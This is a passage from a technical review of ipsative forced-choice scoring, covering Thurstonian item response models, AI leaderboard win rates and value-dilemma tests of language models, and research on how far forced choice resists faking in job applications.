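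Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, tested the defence by simulation, with five to thirty traits and three statements in each block. They used one set of statements that were very strong indicators of their traits, as in earlier simulations, and another set that were about as good as those in a widely used personality inventory. More traits did help in some conditions. The reason is that in a test with two traits, a person whose second trait is only slightly weaker than the first always rejects the second trait's statements and gets the lowest possible score on it, whereas with thirty traits, the same person chooses the second trait's statement in most blocks that don't include the first trait.

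Even so, when higher scores on all the statements indicated more of the trait, the totals stayed constant with thirty traits, as they must. Under the realistic conditions, point-counted scores missed the true values by 0.67 standard deviations (the root mean square error). The 95% interval for an average person therefore runs from 1.31 standard deviations below the mean to 1.31 above it, which includes most of the population. An earlier simulation had estimated reliability at 0.92 for 32 traits. Schulte and colleagues suspect that its statements were unrealistically alike, since those measuring the same trait correlated at 0.9.

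Baron's conditions are defensible, but few tests meet them. Personality traits tend to be correlated, and most questionnaires measure far fewer than thirty traits.

Many tests are only partly ipsative. Their totals vary a little between people if, for example, some statements count against their trait. In *It's All Relative*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) compared forced-choice and rating versions of personality measures in 49 samples and found that most of the forced-choice measures were partly ipsative. Scores were more ipsative when the statements in a block were equally desirable. The more ipsative measures were worse at measuring the intended traits, but faking shifted their average scores less. Matching statements on desirability therefore makes forced choice harder to fake but also makes scores harder to compare between people. Scoring with item response theory, which models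 the choice instead of counting points, reduced this problem but did not remove it.

### Average win rates have a constant total too

People who evaluate AI models often summarise pairwise results by averaging each model's win rates against all the others. In a full round robin, where every model meets every other equally often, these averages have a fixed total, as the points in a block do. Each comparison involves two models and produces exactly one win, split equally if they tie, so the models' averages must average 50%.

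Suppose model A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 80%, and B beats C in 70%. An evaluator then adds model D, which loses 90% of its comparisons with each of the others.

| Model | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average without D | Average with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 80% | 90% | 70% | 76.7% |
| B | 40% | – | 70% | 90% | 55% | 66.7% |
| C | 20% | 30% | – | 90% | 25% | 46.7% |
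| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | – | – | 10% |
| Mean of the averages | | | | | 50% | 50% |

B's average rises from 55% to about 67%, even though B and its results against A and C haven't changed. A strong newcomer would have lowered B's average. Clemans found a similar effect in his ten students' scores when he removed the constant measure and converted the other three to ipsative scores again. The correlations between the old and new ipsative scores were only 0.71, 0.68 and 0.34. On the qualifying exam, one student had been ahead of another by 29.5 to 29.2 but was behind by 34.3 to 39.0 after the change.

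The rule about correlations also applies to win rates. Suppose an evaluator computes average win rates for three models separately in fifty categories of task, such as coding and translation. The three averages add up to 150% in every category. If they vary equally across categories, the correlations between models average −0.5. Three models that all did worse in the same categories would produce the same figure, so it isn't evidence that the models have complementary strengths or that a company should buy two of them. With thirty models, the constant total produces a correlation of about −0.03, which hardly matters on average, though correlations between closely matched models can still be misleading.

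### Values and strengths of AI models

In a different kind of study, researchers present a language model with dilemmas and record which value it favours. The model is the respondent, so comparing models is like comparing Ann and Ben.

A test with four values and ten dilemmas for each pair of values has sixty dilemmas, thirty of them involving honesty. A model picks one value in each dilemma, so its counts for the four values always total sixty, and it can pick honesty more often only by picking other values less often. If model M picks honesty 24 times and model N picks it 18 times, the difference does not necessarily mean that M gives honesty more weight than N does.

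The table gives hypothetical weights that would produce these counts. The weights work like Bradley–Terry scores, and the picks are expected numbers, rounded.

| Value | Weight in M | M's picks | Weight in N | N's picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1.4 | 24 | 3.0 | 18 |
| Kindness | 0 | 12 | 4.0 | 25 |
| Fairness | 0 | 12 | 1.9 | 9 |
| Loyalty | 0 | 12 | 1.7 | 8 |
| Total | | 60 | | 60 |

Honesty has twice the weight in N that it has in M, but N picks it less often because N gives kindness even more weight. The counts would be the same if every weight in M were three points higher, and then M would give honesty more weight than N does. No number of further dilemmas of this kind could show which weights M has. In the manual for their values test, quoted by Clemans, Allport and Vernon similarly warn that an apathetic person's strongest value may be weaker than the weakest value of someone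 who feels strongly about everything.

The scores also depend on which values the test includes. If the researcher replaced kindness with punctuality, and punctuality had a weight of 0 in both models, N would pick honesty 25 times and M would still pick it 24 times. The two models' order on honesty would reverse without any change in either model.

Some comparisons between M and N are sound. In dilemmas that set honesty against kindness, M picks honesty about 80% of the time and N about 27%. If both models faced the same dilemmas, M is more willing to be unkind in order to be honest. This result describes a trade-off and doesn't show how often each model lies. A direct test would measure that, for instance by counting false statements about facts the model demonstrably knows. Such counts have no fixed total, so both models could do well or both could do badly.

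Profiles of strengths have the same flaw if they show each subject relative to the model's own average. Suppose one model scores 80 in coding, 90 in mathematics and 94 in writing, and another scores 60, 50 and 40. Coding is 8 points below the first model's average and 10 points above the second's. The profiles would show coding as a weakness of the first model and a strength of the second, so a programmer who relied on them would choose the model that is worse at coding.

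### When a quality ranking escapes

Abdi notes that ipsative data let us compare the things people ranked but not the people who ranked them. A leaderboard compares the things ranked, so voters who love every chatbot and voters who hate them all can provide equally good evidence about which chatbot is better. The constant total constrains the whole pool of models, but it does not harm a comparison between two models in that pool as long as quality has one dimension.

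Here, one dimension means that a better model has better odds against every opponent than a worse model does. The better model therefore has the higher average in any full round robin, whichever other models take part. Adding D to the pool cut A's lead over B from 15 percentage points to 10, but A stayed ahead.

With more than one dimension, even the order can change. Suppose D is a specialist that wins half its comparisons with A but loses 90% of those with B. A's average is now 63.3% and B's is 66.7%, so B ranks first, although A still beats B 60% of the time. Whoever chooses the pool can therefore influence which model ranks first. A developer could do this accidentally by releasing several models that do unusually well against one competitor.

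Bradley–Terry scores are less sensitive to the pool than average win rates because the model accounts for each opponent's strength. If D's results match what the existing scores predict, adding D does not change the gaps between A, B and C. In the original example, D's results do not match, because D loses equally often to all three, as if they were equally good. With equal numbers of votes on every pair, adding D shrinks B's fitted lead over C from 155 Elo points to 131.

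Scoring every model against a fixed baseline, as Arena-Hard does, avoids the constant total. If C is the baseline, A scores 80% and B scores 70%, and testing D changes neither score. Every candidate could score 90%. But scores are comparable only while the baseline, prompts and judge stay the same.

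## Recovering comparable scores with Thurstonian item response models

Counting points cannot show that Ann has more of every trait than Ben. Item response theory (IRT) instead models how each response depends on a latent trait of the respondent and on properties of the item. In *Item Response Modeling of Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2011) built a model of this kind on Thurstone's law, called Thurstonian IRT. It can produce normative scores from forced choices, but the accuracy of those scores depends heavily on which statements the test author puts together.

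### From a statement to a score

The model starts with a single statement, i, that measures a single trait. The statement's utility is how well it seems to fit the respondent:

Uᵢ = μᵢ + λᵢη₁ + εᵢ

This is the factor formula from the chatbot example. Here μᵢ is again the average utility and εᵢ the remaining error, but η₁ is now the respondent's trait score, measured in standard deviations from the population average. The loading λᵢ is how much the utility rises when the trait score rises by one standard deviation.

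"I keep my paperwork in order" has a positive loading on conscientiousness because it describes conscientious people better than less conscientious people. "I struggle to organize my paperwork" has a negative loading. Psychologists call the first statement positively keyed and the second negatively keyed.

If statement k measures a second trait, η₂, the probability of choosing i depends on both traits:

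P(i over k) = Φ((μᵢ − μₖ + λᵢη₁ − λₖη₂) / √(ψᵢ² + ψₖ²))

In practice, the model has one free intercept per pair in place of μᵢ − μₖ, because scoring a person doesn't require the average utilities.

For larger blocks, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares first convert each ranking of n statements into n(n − 1)/2 pairwise choices. The table shows the coding for a respondent who ranks four statements in the order B, A, D, C. A 1 means that the respondent ranked the first statement in the pair higher.

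| Response | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only "most" (B) and "least" (C) | 0 | 1 | missing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The six binary outcomes from ranking four items could form 64 patterns, but only 24 can occur, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Outcomes that involve the same item also have correlated errors. If the wording of B happens to appeal to someone, B is more likely to be chosen in all three of its comparisons. The model accounts for these correlations when it estimates the loadings.

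People do seem to answer in roughly this way. In 2018, Sass and colleagues asked respondents to think aloud while ranking blocks of three statements. They reported comparing the statements in pairs, and 76% had no difficulty keeping all three in mind (described in Bürkner, Schulte and Holling, 2019, *On the Statistical and Practical Limitations of Thurstonian IRT Models*). A block of four requires six comparisons instead of three, so the assumption is less safe there.

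To score the responses, software first estimates the loadings, intercepts, error variances and correlations between traits from the whole sample. Then, for each person, it multiplies together the probabilities of all the choices that person made, and multiplies the result by the density of the trait scores in the population, which the model assumes to be normal. The person's scores are the values of η that make this product largest. This method, called maximum a posteriori estimation, pulls scores toward the population average when there are few choices.

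As in other Thurstonian models, the analyst has to fix some values in advance. Every trait variance is set to 1, and in blocks of three or more items, one error variance per block is also fixed. If the questionnaire uses pairs, the analyst has to fix all the error variances, and if it also measures only two traits, two loadings as well.

### Where the level comes from

Nothing so far guarantees that the scores will be normative. Suppose that both statements in a pair are positively keyed and have the same loading, λ. The part of the formula that depends on the person is then

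λη₁ − λη₂ = λ(η₁ − η₂)

Raising both traits by the same amount changes nothing. If the second statement has the loading −λ instead, the expression becomes

λη₁ − (−λ)η₂ = λ(η₁ + η₂)

This rises when both traits rise, so the choice carries information about the person's level.

Suppose Ann scores 1.5 on calmness and 1 on conscientiousness, and Ben scores −0.5 and −1. Both score half a standard deviation higher on calmness than on conscientiousness. The table shows how often each would choose a calmness statement with a loading of 0.8 over various conscientiousness statements, if the intercept is zero and each utility has a variance of 1.

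| Loading of the conscientiousness statement | Ann chooses calmness | Ben chooses calmness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 68% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 54% |
| −0.8 | 99% | 8% |

The middle row shows that a difference in loadings also helps. With enough choices of the kinds in the top two rows, an analyst could work out that η₁ − η₂ is 0.5 for Ann and that 0.8η₁ − 0.5η₂ is 0.7, so η₁ is 1.5 and η₂ is 1. But this solution is sensitive to error. If chance turned 0.7 into 0.76, the estimate of Ann's calmness would rise from 1.5 to 1.7. The same error of 0.06 in the reversed pair's 0.8(η₁ + η₂) would raise it only to 1.54.

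Bürkner (2022), in *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, calls the general mechanism "differential weighting of responses" and finds it in all the models that aim at normative scores from forced choices. If the two loadings are equal in every pair, the choices cannot identify the trait scores at all. Bürkner also measures how much each pair can contribute. Statistical information is roughly the reciprocal of an estimate's squared standard error. If an analyst could observe the difference in utilities directly, one pair would give this much information about the average of the two traits:

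(λ₁ − λ₂)² / (2 − λ₁² − λ₂²)

and this much about the difference between them:

(λ₁ + λ₂)² / (4(2 − λ₁² − λ₂²))

Loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.08 for the average, while 0.8 and −0.8 give 3.56, about 44 times as much. The reversed pair gives no information about the difference, so a good test needs both kinds of pair. Bürkner proved that, in a balanced design, the best mixture is half of each kind, with every loading as strong as possible. With five traits, 20 pairs and loadings of up to 0.8, the best mixed design has a typical standard error of 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.73 for the best design with only positively keyed statements.

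### Choosing as accepting and rejecting

An older model gets at the level differently. In 2005, Stephen Stark, Oleksandr Chernyshenko and Fritz Drasgow described the multi-unidimensional pairwise-preference model, in which choosing i over k means accepting i and rejecting k as two independent decisions. If Pᵢ and Pₖ are the probabilities that the person would accept each statement on its own, then

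P(i over k) = Pᵢ(1 − Pₖ) / (Pᵢ(1 − Pₖ) + (1 − Pᵢ)Pₖ)

Someone who would accept one statement 80% of the time and another 60% of the time chooses the first in 73% of comparisons between them. The log-odds of choosing the first statement equal its log-odds of acceptance minus the second's, so for any one person this is a Bradley–Terry model.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares explain in their later paper on ipsative data that the two approaches suit different tasks. Thurstonian IRT assumes that utility keeps rising, or keeps falling, as the trait increases. The older model also allows for statements such as "My attention to detail is about average", which fit people in the middle best. However, it handles only pairs, and its developers treated the statements' properties as known. Researchers using it first estimate those properties from trials in which people judge one statement at a time, so biases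 in those judgments can carry over into the forced-choice scores. Thurstonian IRT estimates everything from the choices and works with blocks of any size, so publishers can use it to rescore questionnaires they already have.

### Recovery in simulations

In a simulation, researchers can compare estimated trait scores with the true ones, because they set the respondents' traits themselves. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares simulated samples of 1,000 people answering statements with strong loadings, between 0.65 and 0.95. The table gives the correlation between true and estimated trait scores.

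| Design | All statements positively keyed | Mixed keying |
|---|---|---|
| Two traits correlated at 0.5, pairs | about 0.35 | 0.87–0.92 |
| Two uncorrelated traits, pairs | about 0.60 | 0.87–0.92 |
| Two traits correlated at −0.5, pairs | about 0.79 | 0.87–0.92 |
| Five traits, 30 pairs | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Five traits, 20 blocks of three | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Five traits, 15 blocks of four | 0.87 | 0.94 |

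In the mixed two-trait tests, the lower figure is for 12 pairs and the higher for 24. Doubling the number of pairs hardly helped the positively keyed tests, because more questions about the difference between two traits add little information about the level of either.

The correlation between traits also affects how much information a pair of statements gives. In the information formula that Brown and Maydeu-Olivares derive, two positively keyed statements with equal loadings give information about one trait in proportion to (1 − r)², where r is the correlation between the traits. At r = 0.5 the pair gives a quarter as much information as it would if the traits were uncorrelated, and at r = −0.5 it gives 2.25 times as much. Test authors can't choose r freely. Relabelling neuroticism as emotional stability changes the sign of its correlations with other traits, but it also reverses the keying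 of its statements.

All three five-trait designs used the same 60 statements. Larger blocks did better because they produce more comparisons: 30 for pairs, 60 for blocks of three and 90 for blocks of four.

The simulations also showed that reliability estimates can be too high. Real test-takers' true scores are unknown, so analysts estimate reliability from the model's standard errors. For mixed blocks of three or four, this overstated the true reliability by only 2% or 3%. For positively keyed blocks of four, the estimate was 0.91 when the true reliability was 0.75. These tests give a great deal of information about people whose traits are close together and almost none about other people, and the usual formula averages poorly across the two groups.

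### The Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares then tried the model on a commercial test that produces fully ipsative scores when scored by points. The Customer Contact Styles Questionnaire measures 16 traits relevant to sales and customer service, using 128 positively keyed statements in 32 blocks of four. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 5 and then mark the statements in the block that are most and least like them, so the same people supply both ratings and choices.

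The main sample was 610 people from nine British organisations, of whom 255 were job applicants and the rest took part in return for feedback. The second sample was 219 call-centre operators, whose performance was measured by the bonus each earned that year. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares scored the ratings and the choices in two ways, by points and by IRT. They used the statements' properties, estimated from the main sample, to score the operators.

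| | Ratings, points | Ratings, IRT | Choices, points | Choices, IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of people's average scores | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Average correlation between scales | 0.22 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| Median estimated reliability | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Average correlation with bonus | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

The last two columns use the same choices, so the improvement comes entirely from the scoring. People could again score high or low on most scales at once. The scales no longer had to correlate negatively on average, and spurious negative correlations with performance shrank. Flexibility, for instance, correlated −0.21 with the bonus under points scoring and −0.05 under IRT scoring. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares concluded that the problem of ipsative data had been "effectively solved".

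Their own figures support a weaker claim. With IRT scoring, the average correlation between scales moved about two-thirds of the way from the ipsative value to the rating value. Some of the remaining gap may come from a flaw in the ratings, since people who agree with everything make all scales look related. But within single scales, IRT scoring barely changed the median correlation between choices and ratings, which rose from 0.68 to 0.70, even though respondents had rated the same statements moments before choosing among them.

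The reliability of 0.80 is also doubtful. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares allow for an overstatement of about 3%, but that figure comes from simulated tests with mixed keying, which this questionnaire lacks. The error is probably smaller with 16 traits than with five, but the table does not show its size. The model was also too large for the software to compute how well it fitted the data.

Mixed keying did not guarantee high reliability with real people either. For their 2011 paper, Brown and Maydeu-Olivares gave 438 British volunteers a test of five broad traits in 20 blocks of three, with a third of the statements negatively keyed. Estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.60 to 0.77, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for ratings of the same statements. Most loadings were between 0.5 and 0.7, well below those in the simulations.

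### How much ipsativity remains

Mixed keying is hard to use in settings such as hiring, where forced choice is most wanted, because few job applicants will say that they struggle to organize their paperwork. It therefore matters in practice how well the model works when every statement is keyed the same way.

Bürkner and colleagues found that the Thurstonian model recovers scores poorly when there are only three to five traits and all items are keyed in the same direction. They ran simulations, each with 2,000 respondents answering blocks of three items. With three uncorrelated traits, strong loadings and nine blocks per trait, reliability was 0.59 with equal keying and 0.88 with mixed keying. When the true correlation between traits was 0.3, the estimated scores correlated at about −0.40, close to the −0.5 that a constant total would force on three scales. In the most favourable condition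 with that true correlation, which had five traits and 27 blocks per trait, reliability reached 0.73, but the estimated scores were still almost uncorrelated.

Better software would not have helped. Bürkner and colleagues fitted the model with three programs that use different statistical methods. In one equally keyed example, the programs' scores correlated between 0.96 and 0.99 with each other but only between 0.78 and 0.85 with the truth, so the missing information was missing from the choices. (Mixed designs had troubles of their own. In the longest five-trait tests, one program found a solution in only about a third of trials.)

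Under conditions modelled on the Occupational Personality Questionnaire, Bürkner and colleagues reported accurate, non-ipsative scores with 30 traits, even with equal keying. The same three researchers, in Schulte and colleagues, later qualified this result. In the simulations described earlier, with loadings like those of an ordinary personality inventory, Thurstonian IRT scores differed from the true scores by at least 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.67 for points-based scores. This is a real improvement, but the 95% interval for an average person still covers 63% of the population.

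To check the level directly, they also correlated people's true and estimated averages across all traits. The correlation never exceeded 0.85 with equal keying, even with 30 traits and very strong loadings. Mixed keying produced high correlations, including for simple point-counting. Restoring the level therefore depends more on the choice of statements than on the scoring model.

The two results for 30 traits are compatible. If the traits are uncorrelated, people's averages across them have a standard deviation of only 0.18, so a test can get the average wrong and still place people fairly well on each trait. The error would matter more to an employer who adds up the traits to rank applicants than to a counsellor who looks at each trait separately.

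According to Schulte and colleagues, most of the information about a person's level in equally keyed tests comes from the correlations between traits, and much less comes from differences in loadings. Suppose that calmness and sociability correlate at 0.5 and ambition is unrelated to both. People whose calmness and sociability both exceed their ambition then tend to have a higher average over the three traits. The model uses this pattern to estimate a person's level. The estimate is reasonable for people in general, but it is wrong for someone who departs from the pattern, and that person's choices can't correct it.

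Evidence is mixed on whether Thurstonian scores correlate better with real criteria than point-counted scores do. Schulte and colleagues cite work by Fisher and others in which the average correlation with job performance was 0.00 for Thurstonian scores and 0.38 for point-counted scores from the same questionnaires. Other comparisons found the two methods about equal or favoured Thurstonian scoring.

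Jansen and Schulze conclude that splitting the statements into blocks, which simplifies the original Thurstonian models, itself biases the results, and that mixed keying defeats the purpose of reducing response tendencies. In a 2022 paper, Bürkner is more hopeful about equal keying, provided respondents say how strongly they prefer a statement. In conditions resembling a test with matched pairs, a two-way choice kept about 13% of the information in the underlying utility difference, while five response categories kept about 65% and ten kept 85%.

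On that basis, Bürkner lists conditions for a reliability above 0.8 without reversed statements: 90 pairs with five response categories, ten traits with some negative correlations, an average loading of 0.8, and loadings that differ by 0.2 within a pair. The loadings are the hardest condition to meet. They averaged 0.5 in the inventory that Schulte and colleagues used as their model of realistic statements. Statements with loadings near 0.8 tend to say nearly the same thing, which suits narrow traits better than broad ones.

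### What an AI evaluator would need

A leaderboard vote is the wrong kind of data for this model because it compares two answers on overall quality. To score answers on several criteria, an evaluator would have to change the question, as the Army did with its officers. The judge would read one answer and choose the statement that best describes it from a set such as "supports its claims with evidence", "is easy to follow" and "keeps to the question". Each answer would then take the place of the respondent, with traits such as accuracy, clarity and relevance.

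The evaluator would need several such criteria, preferably ones that are not all positively correlated. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because language models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most others. These correlations would make equally keyed statements least informative about the models' levels on the criteria, which is what the evaluator most wants to know.

The statements would need known loadings that differ within blocks, and some should be negatively keyed, such as "makes claims it does not support". These reversed statements are less likely to encourage faking here than in a hiring test, where applicants describe themselves, because the judge picks the statements that describe the chatbot's answer. However, they allow the judge's general impression of the answer to affect the scores again. A judge who likes an answer will choose "is easy to follow"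 over "makes claims it does not support" without checking any claims, and the item response model will treat that choice as evidence of both clarity and accuracy.

Estimating the loadings takes many cases. Schulte and colleagues found little improvement beyond about 300 respondents. If each chatbot answer is treated as a respondent, 300 answers and 20 blocks of three would require 6,000 rankings, which costs little with an LLM judge but is expensive with human experts. The evaluator could then average the scores of each chatbot's answers. Treating the chatbots themselves as respondents would require hundreds of them. Arena lists more than 400, but many are versions of one another, so they are a poor substitute for independent draws from a population.

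Schulte and colleagues and Bürkner review applications to questionnaires about people, none of which involve AI outputs. Ameli and colleagues proposed a related covariance model for Arena, but it uses votes on whole answers and does not score them on named criteria.

A closer precedent is 360-degree feedback, in which colleagues assess someone's behaviour at work. Brown, Inceoglu and Lin applied Thurstonian IRT to it in 2017. Bürkner and colleagues report that the forced-choice scores agreed better with another measure than conventionally scored ratings did, but that measure was also a forced-choice test, which favoured the forced-choice scores. The ratings did equally well once the model for them included a term for each rater's general bias. An AI evaluator with ratings on several criteria could try that correction before writing any forced-choice blocks.

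## How well forced choice resists faking in people

In psychology, faking means distorting answers on purpose to gain something, such as a job or a university place. Forced choice reduces faking on average, but how much depends on how closely the statements match in desirability and on how researchers measure faking's effect on scores.

### The argument from equal desirability

The argument for desirability matching is that if all the statements in a block look equally good, an applicant who wants to impress may as well choose the most accurate one. A University of Illinois news article puts this more strongly, saying that people "have to respond according to their true selves".

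Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues (2024), in *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data*, cite an estimate that 32% of American job applicants exaggerate their good points. They also cite a study that retested applicants anonymously and found that 30% to 50% had raised their scores noticeably when applying. These differences between people do more harm than the exaggeration itself, because when only a third of applicants exaggerate, they overtake honest ones. If all applicants raised their scores by the same amount, and the scale had room for it, their order would stay the same.

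Test authors usually ask a panel to rate how desirable each statement is, then group statements with similar average ratings into blocks so that they look equally good. But desirability depends on the job. *Modeling Faking in the Multidimensional Forced-Choice Format* (Frick, 2021) describes an experiment in which people claimed to be more agreeable when applying for work as a nurse than as a manager. An applicant for a nursing job might therefore see an obvious best answer in a block matched for managers.

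People also disagree about what is desirable, as Kleinbub and Seitz (2026) discuss in *When perceptions of social desirability differ*. Suppose half of a panel rates "I take risks" 5 out of 5 and the other half rates it 1, while everyone rates "I am quiet" 3. The two averages match, but every panel member has a clear favourite. Fakers who see this pair will choose the statement they think employers want, which may have little to do with their own traits. *Mixed-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative that matches statements by how far individual raters agree about them.

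Desirability can also change when statements appear together. Someone who rates two statements on separate pages may give both a 4, then see them side by side and notice that one is slightly more impressive. Frick cites research from 1960 and 1970 that suggests people make these finer distinctions. *Spotting the “Ideal” Personality Response* (Hughes, Dunlop and colleagues, 2021) studied how far 436 people agreed on the ideal applicant's answers. Agreement was higher for poorly matched blocks, which is consistent with the argument for matching.

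Even matching the options perfectly on desirability would not guarantee honest answers. According to Frick, an applicant who sees no best answer might tell the truth, but might also answer at random or search for smaller differences in desirability. Some applicants may believe their honest answer is the most impressive one, which does no harm, but random answers are harmful because they carry no information about the person.

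### Which blocks people can still fake

Frick built the Faking Mixture Model to estimate how easily people can fake each block. In the model, a person under pressure either fakes a block, ranking its statements by how good they look, or answers it honestly, as the Thurstonian model describes. If fakers agree on one ranking, the block is easy to fake. If their answers are spread evenly over all six possible rankings of three statements, the statements are well matched on how good they look.

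The 1,244 participants answered 20 blocks of three statements, first honestly and then as if applying for a master's programme in psychology. One group of 592 received blocks that the test's developers had matched using ratings from 33 psychology students. For the other 652, a more desirable statement replaced one of the three in seven of the blocks. All seven altered blocks were easier to fake than the matched originals.

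But fakers preferred some rankings over others in every matched block. In one block, they tended to put "I like to talk to strangers" ahead of "I have difficulty imagining things" and "I worry about things". In another, they agreed only that "I am often sad" should not come first, which left four of the six rankings open. Answers to a block like that may still reveal something about a person's traits, though Frick's model treats the choice among the remaining rankings as random.

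This was close to a worst case, because the instructions told participants which traits the university wanted, and the model predicted that at least 99% of them would fake on any given block. The students had also rated how desirable the statements were in general, not for a psychology course. Frick recommends first matching statements on desirability ratings, then testing the finished blocks on people who are trying to fake.

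### How much average scores rise

Most studies measure faking by how much the average score rises when people have a reason to impress. Dividing the rise by the standard deviation gives Cohen's d. With a d of 0.5, the average faker scores higher than 69% of honest respondents.

In *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, Cao and Drasgow (2019) combined studies that compared forced-choice scores in low-stakes and high-stakes settings, and found an overall difference of only d = 0.06. Tests with statements balanced for desirability resisted faking better. Scores on traits that mattered for the job rose more than scores on other traits, so applicants evidently adjust their answers to the job.

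Martínez and Salgado (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, give a good reason to distrust the 0.06. One study of a US military test supplied more than 120,000 of the people in the analysis. Its supposedly honest group took the test alongside real selection measures, and nobody told them it was only for research. They probably had much the same reason to fake as the applicants, and if both groups faked equally, the comparison would show no difference.

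Martínez and Salgado's own meta-analysis covers 82 samples and 106,266 people, and reports results for the Big Five traits: emotional stability, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The abstract highlights conscientiousness, with an effect (δ, which is d corrected for measurement error) of 0.49 for quasi-ipsative (partly ipsative) tests and 1.27 for fully ipsative tests. These figures come only from studies in which the same people answer honestly and then fake on instruction. In the other kinds of study, the effect is larger for quasi-ipsative tests.

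| Effect on conscientiousness (δ) | Ipsative tests | Quasi-ipsative tests |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, same people twice | 1.27 (366 people) | 0.49 (3,332 people) |
| Laboratory, separate groups | 0.20 (588 people) | 0.64 (5,214 people) |
| Real job applicants | 0.15 (912 people) | 0.43 (93,840 people) |

The 1.27 rests on six small samples, so the table is weak support for Martínez and Salgado's conclusion that quasi-ipsative tests resist faking best.

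They also conclude that faking may be partly a laboratory phenomenon. The results for emotional stability fit that conclusion. The effect for quasi-ipsative tests was 0.61 when the same people answered both honestly and under instructions to fake, but 0.05 among real applicants. The results for conscientiousness fit less well, as the right-hand column shows. Some drop is to be expected, because everyone in a laboratory study is told to fake, while only some applicants choose to. Applicant studies also have a weakness, because they usually compare applicants with other people, such as current employees, who may differ from them in ways unrelated to faking.

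Among real applicants, conscientiousness scores rose almost as much on quasi-ipsative forced-choice tests as on ratings, with uncorrected effects of 0.35 and 0.37. Emotional stability scores rose much less on forced-choice tests (0.05) than on ratings (0.34). But the ratings figures come from earlier meta-analyses of other studies, so differences in jobs and applicants could hide or exaggerate the benefit of forced choice. The forced-choice figure for conscientiousness also probably depends on one or two huge samples, since its nine samples include 93,840 people, while the seven for emotional stability include only 1,598.

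Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, avoided this problem by including only studies that used matched versions of both formats. Faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 standard deviations and ratings by 0.75. For traits desirable in the setting, the increases were 0.61 and 0.99. This is the fairest comparison of the two formats, and it suggests that forced choice removes somewhat less than half of the rise in average scores.

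### Why a small rise proves little

A test can show no rise in scores because it resists faking or because it cannot detect the kind of faking that took place. In the earlier example, Ann was two standard deviations above Ben on both calmness and conscientiousness, but pairs of positively keyed statements with equal loadings could not tell them apart. If Ben pretends to be two standard deviations higher on both traits, his answers to those pairs will not change, and a researcher will find no inflation.

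When a test is scored by counting points, a faker can gain points on one scale only by losing them on others. In the six laboratory samples that produced the 1.27 rise in conscientiousness, agreeableness fell by 0.63. Averaging the two effects would make the faking look much milder than it was. This may partly explain why Chawota and colleagues found smaller shifts on more ipsative tests.

Even on a single scale, faking can change how applicants rank without changing the average score. Suppose half of all applicants raise their conscientiousness by one standard deviation at the expense of agreeableness, and the other half do the reverse, regardless of their true scores. Neither average moves, so d is zero for both traits. Yet the faked scores would correlate only 0.71 with the honest ones, even on a test without measurement error. If everyone instead raised their conscientiousness by one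 standard deviation, d would be 1 and the correlation would be perfect. An employer who wants the most conscientious applicants would do much better in the second case.

A better test of resistance is whether people keep their rank order and whether their scores still predict outcomes such as job performance. To check rank order, researchers give the same people the test twice, once with nothing at stake and once with a reason to impress, and correlate the scores. They can occasionally do this in real settings. Frick cites a study of high-school students who took a test for career guidance and again months later when they were looking for work.

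Seitz and colleagues point out that the effect of faking on prediction depends on how faking relates to the outcome. If the applicants who best guess what an employer wants are also the best salespeople, faking could change applicants' rank order without making the test worse at predicting sales performance.

Few studies have checked whether faking changes individuals' rank order, and their results are less encouraging than those for average scores. In 2021, Frick knew of only two. Heggestad and colleagues found in 2006 that people could fake forced choice and ratings to a similar degree, and Wetzel and colleagues found that faking changed the rank order in both formats.

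Speer and colleagues found that forced choice and ratings predicted outcomes about equally well overall, but that forced choice predicted them better when people were faking. The correlation between forced-choice scores and ratings fell from 0.73 when people answered both honestly to 0.59 when they faked the forced-choice version, so faking distorted the scores but did not remove the differences between people.

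### The keying paradox

Bürkner describes a paradox in using forced choice for hiring, which is that the pairs that resist faking are poor at producing comparable scores. The slides *Measuring Personality in High-Stakes Situations* give two examples. In the first, an applicant for a sales job must choose between "outgoing, sociable" and "handles stress well". Both sound good, so the applicant may choose honestly, but the choice mainly shows which of the two traits is stronger. In the second, the applicant must choose between being outgoing and "tends to be lazy". An honest answer would reveal a lot about the person's overall level, but almost every applicant will choose "outgoing".

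The reversed pair separated Ann and Ben best because Ben, unlike Ann, rarely chose the calmness statement. If Ben wants a job, he will choose it every time too, and the pair will become one of the least informative in the test.

One option is to use only equally keyed pairs and to get more information from each pair through graded comparisons, in which respondents say how strongly they prefer one statement. The University of Illinois article reports that graded versions improved reliability in two samples totaling more than 4,000 respondents, and that respondents preferred them to the usual two-way choice.

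Reliable scores can still be faked. In *The Fakeability of Personality Measurement with Graded Paired Comparisons*, Schulte, Kaup and colleagues (2024) gave 573 people either graded comparisons or ratings, first with instructions to be honest and then in an imagined job application. Average scores rose less with graded comparisons, but honest and faked scores did not correlate better than with ratings. Under some conditions the correlation was negative, so people with higher honest scores tended to get lower scores when they faked. Measuring only the rise in averages would have made graded comparisons look successful.

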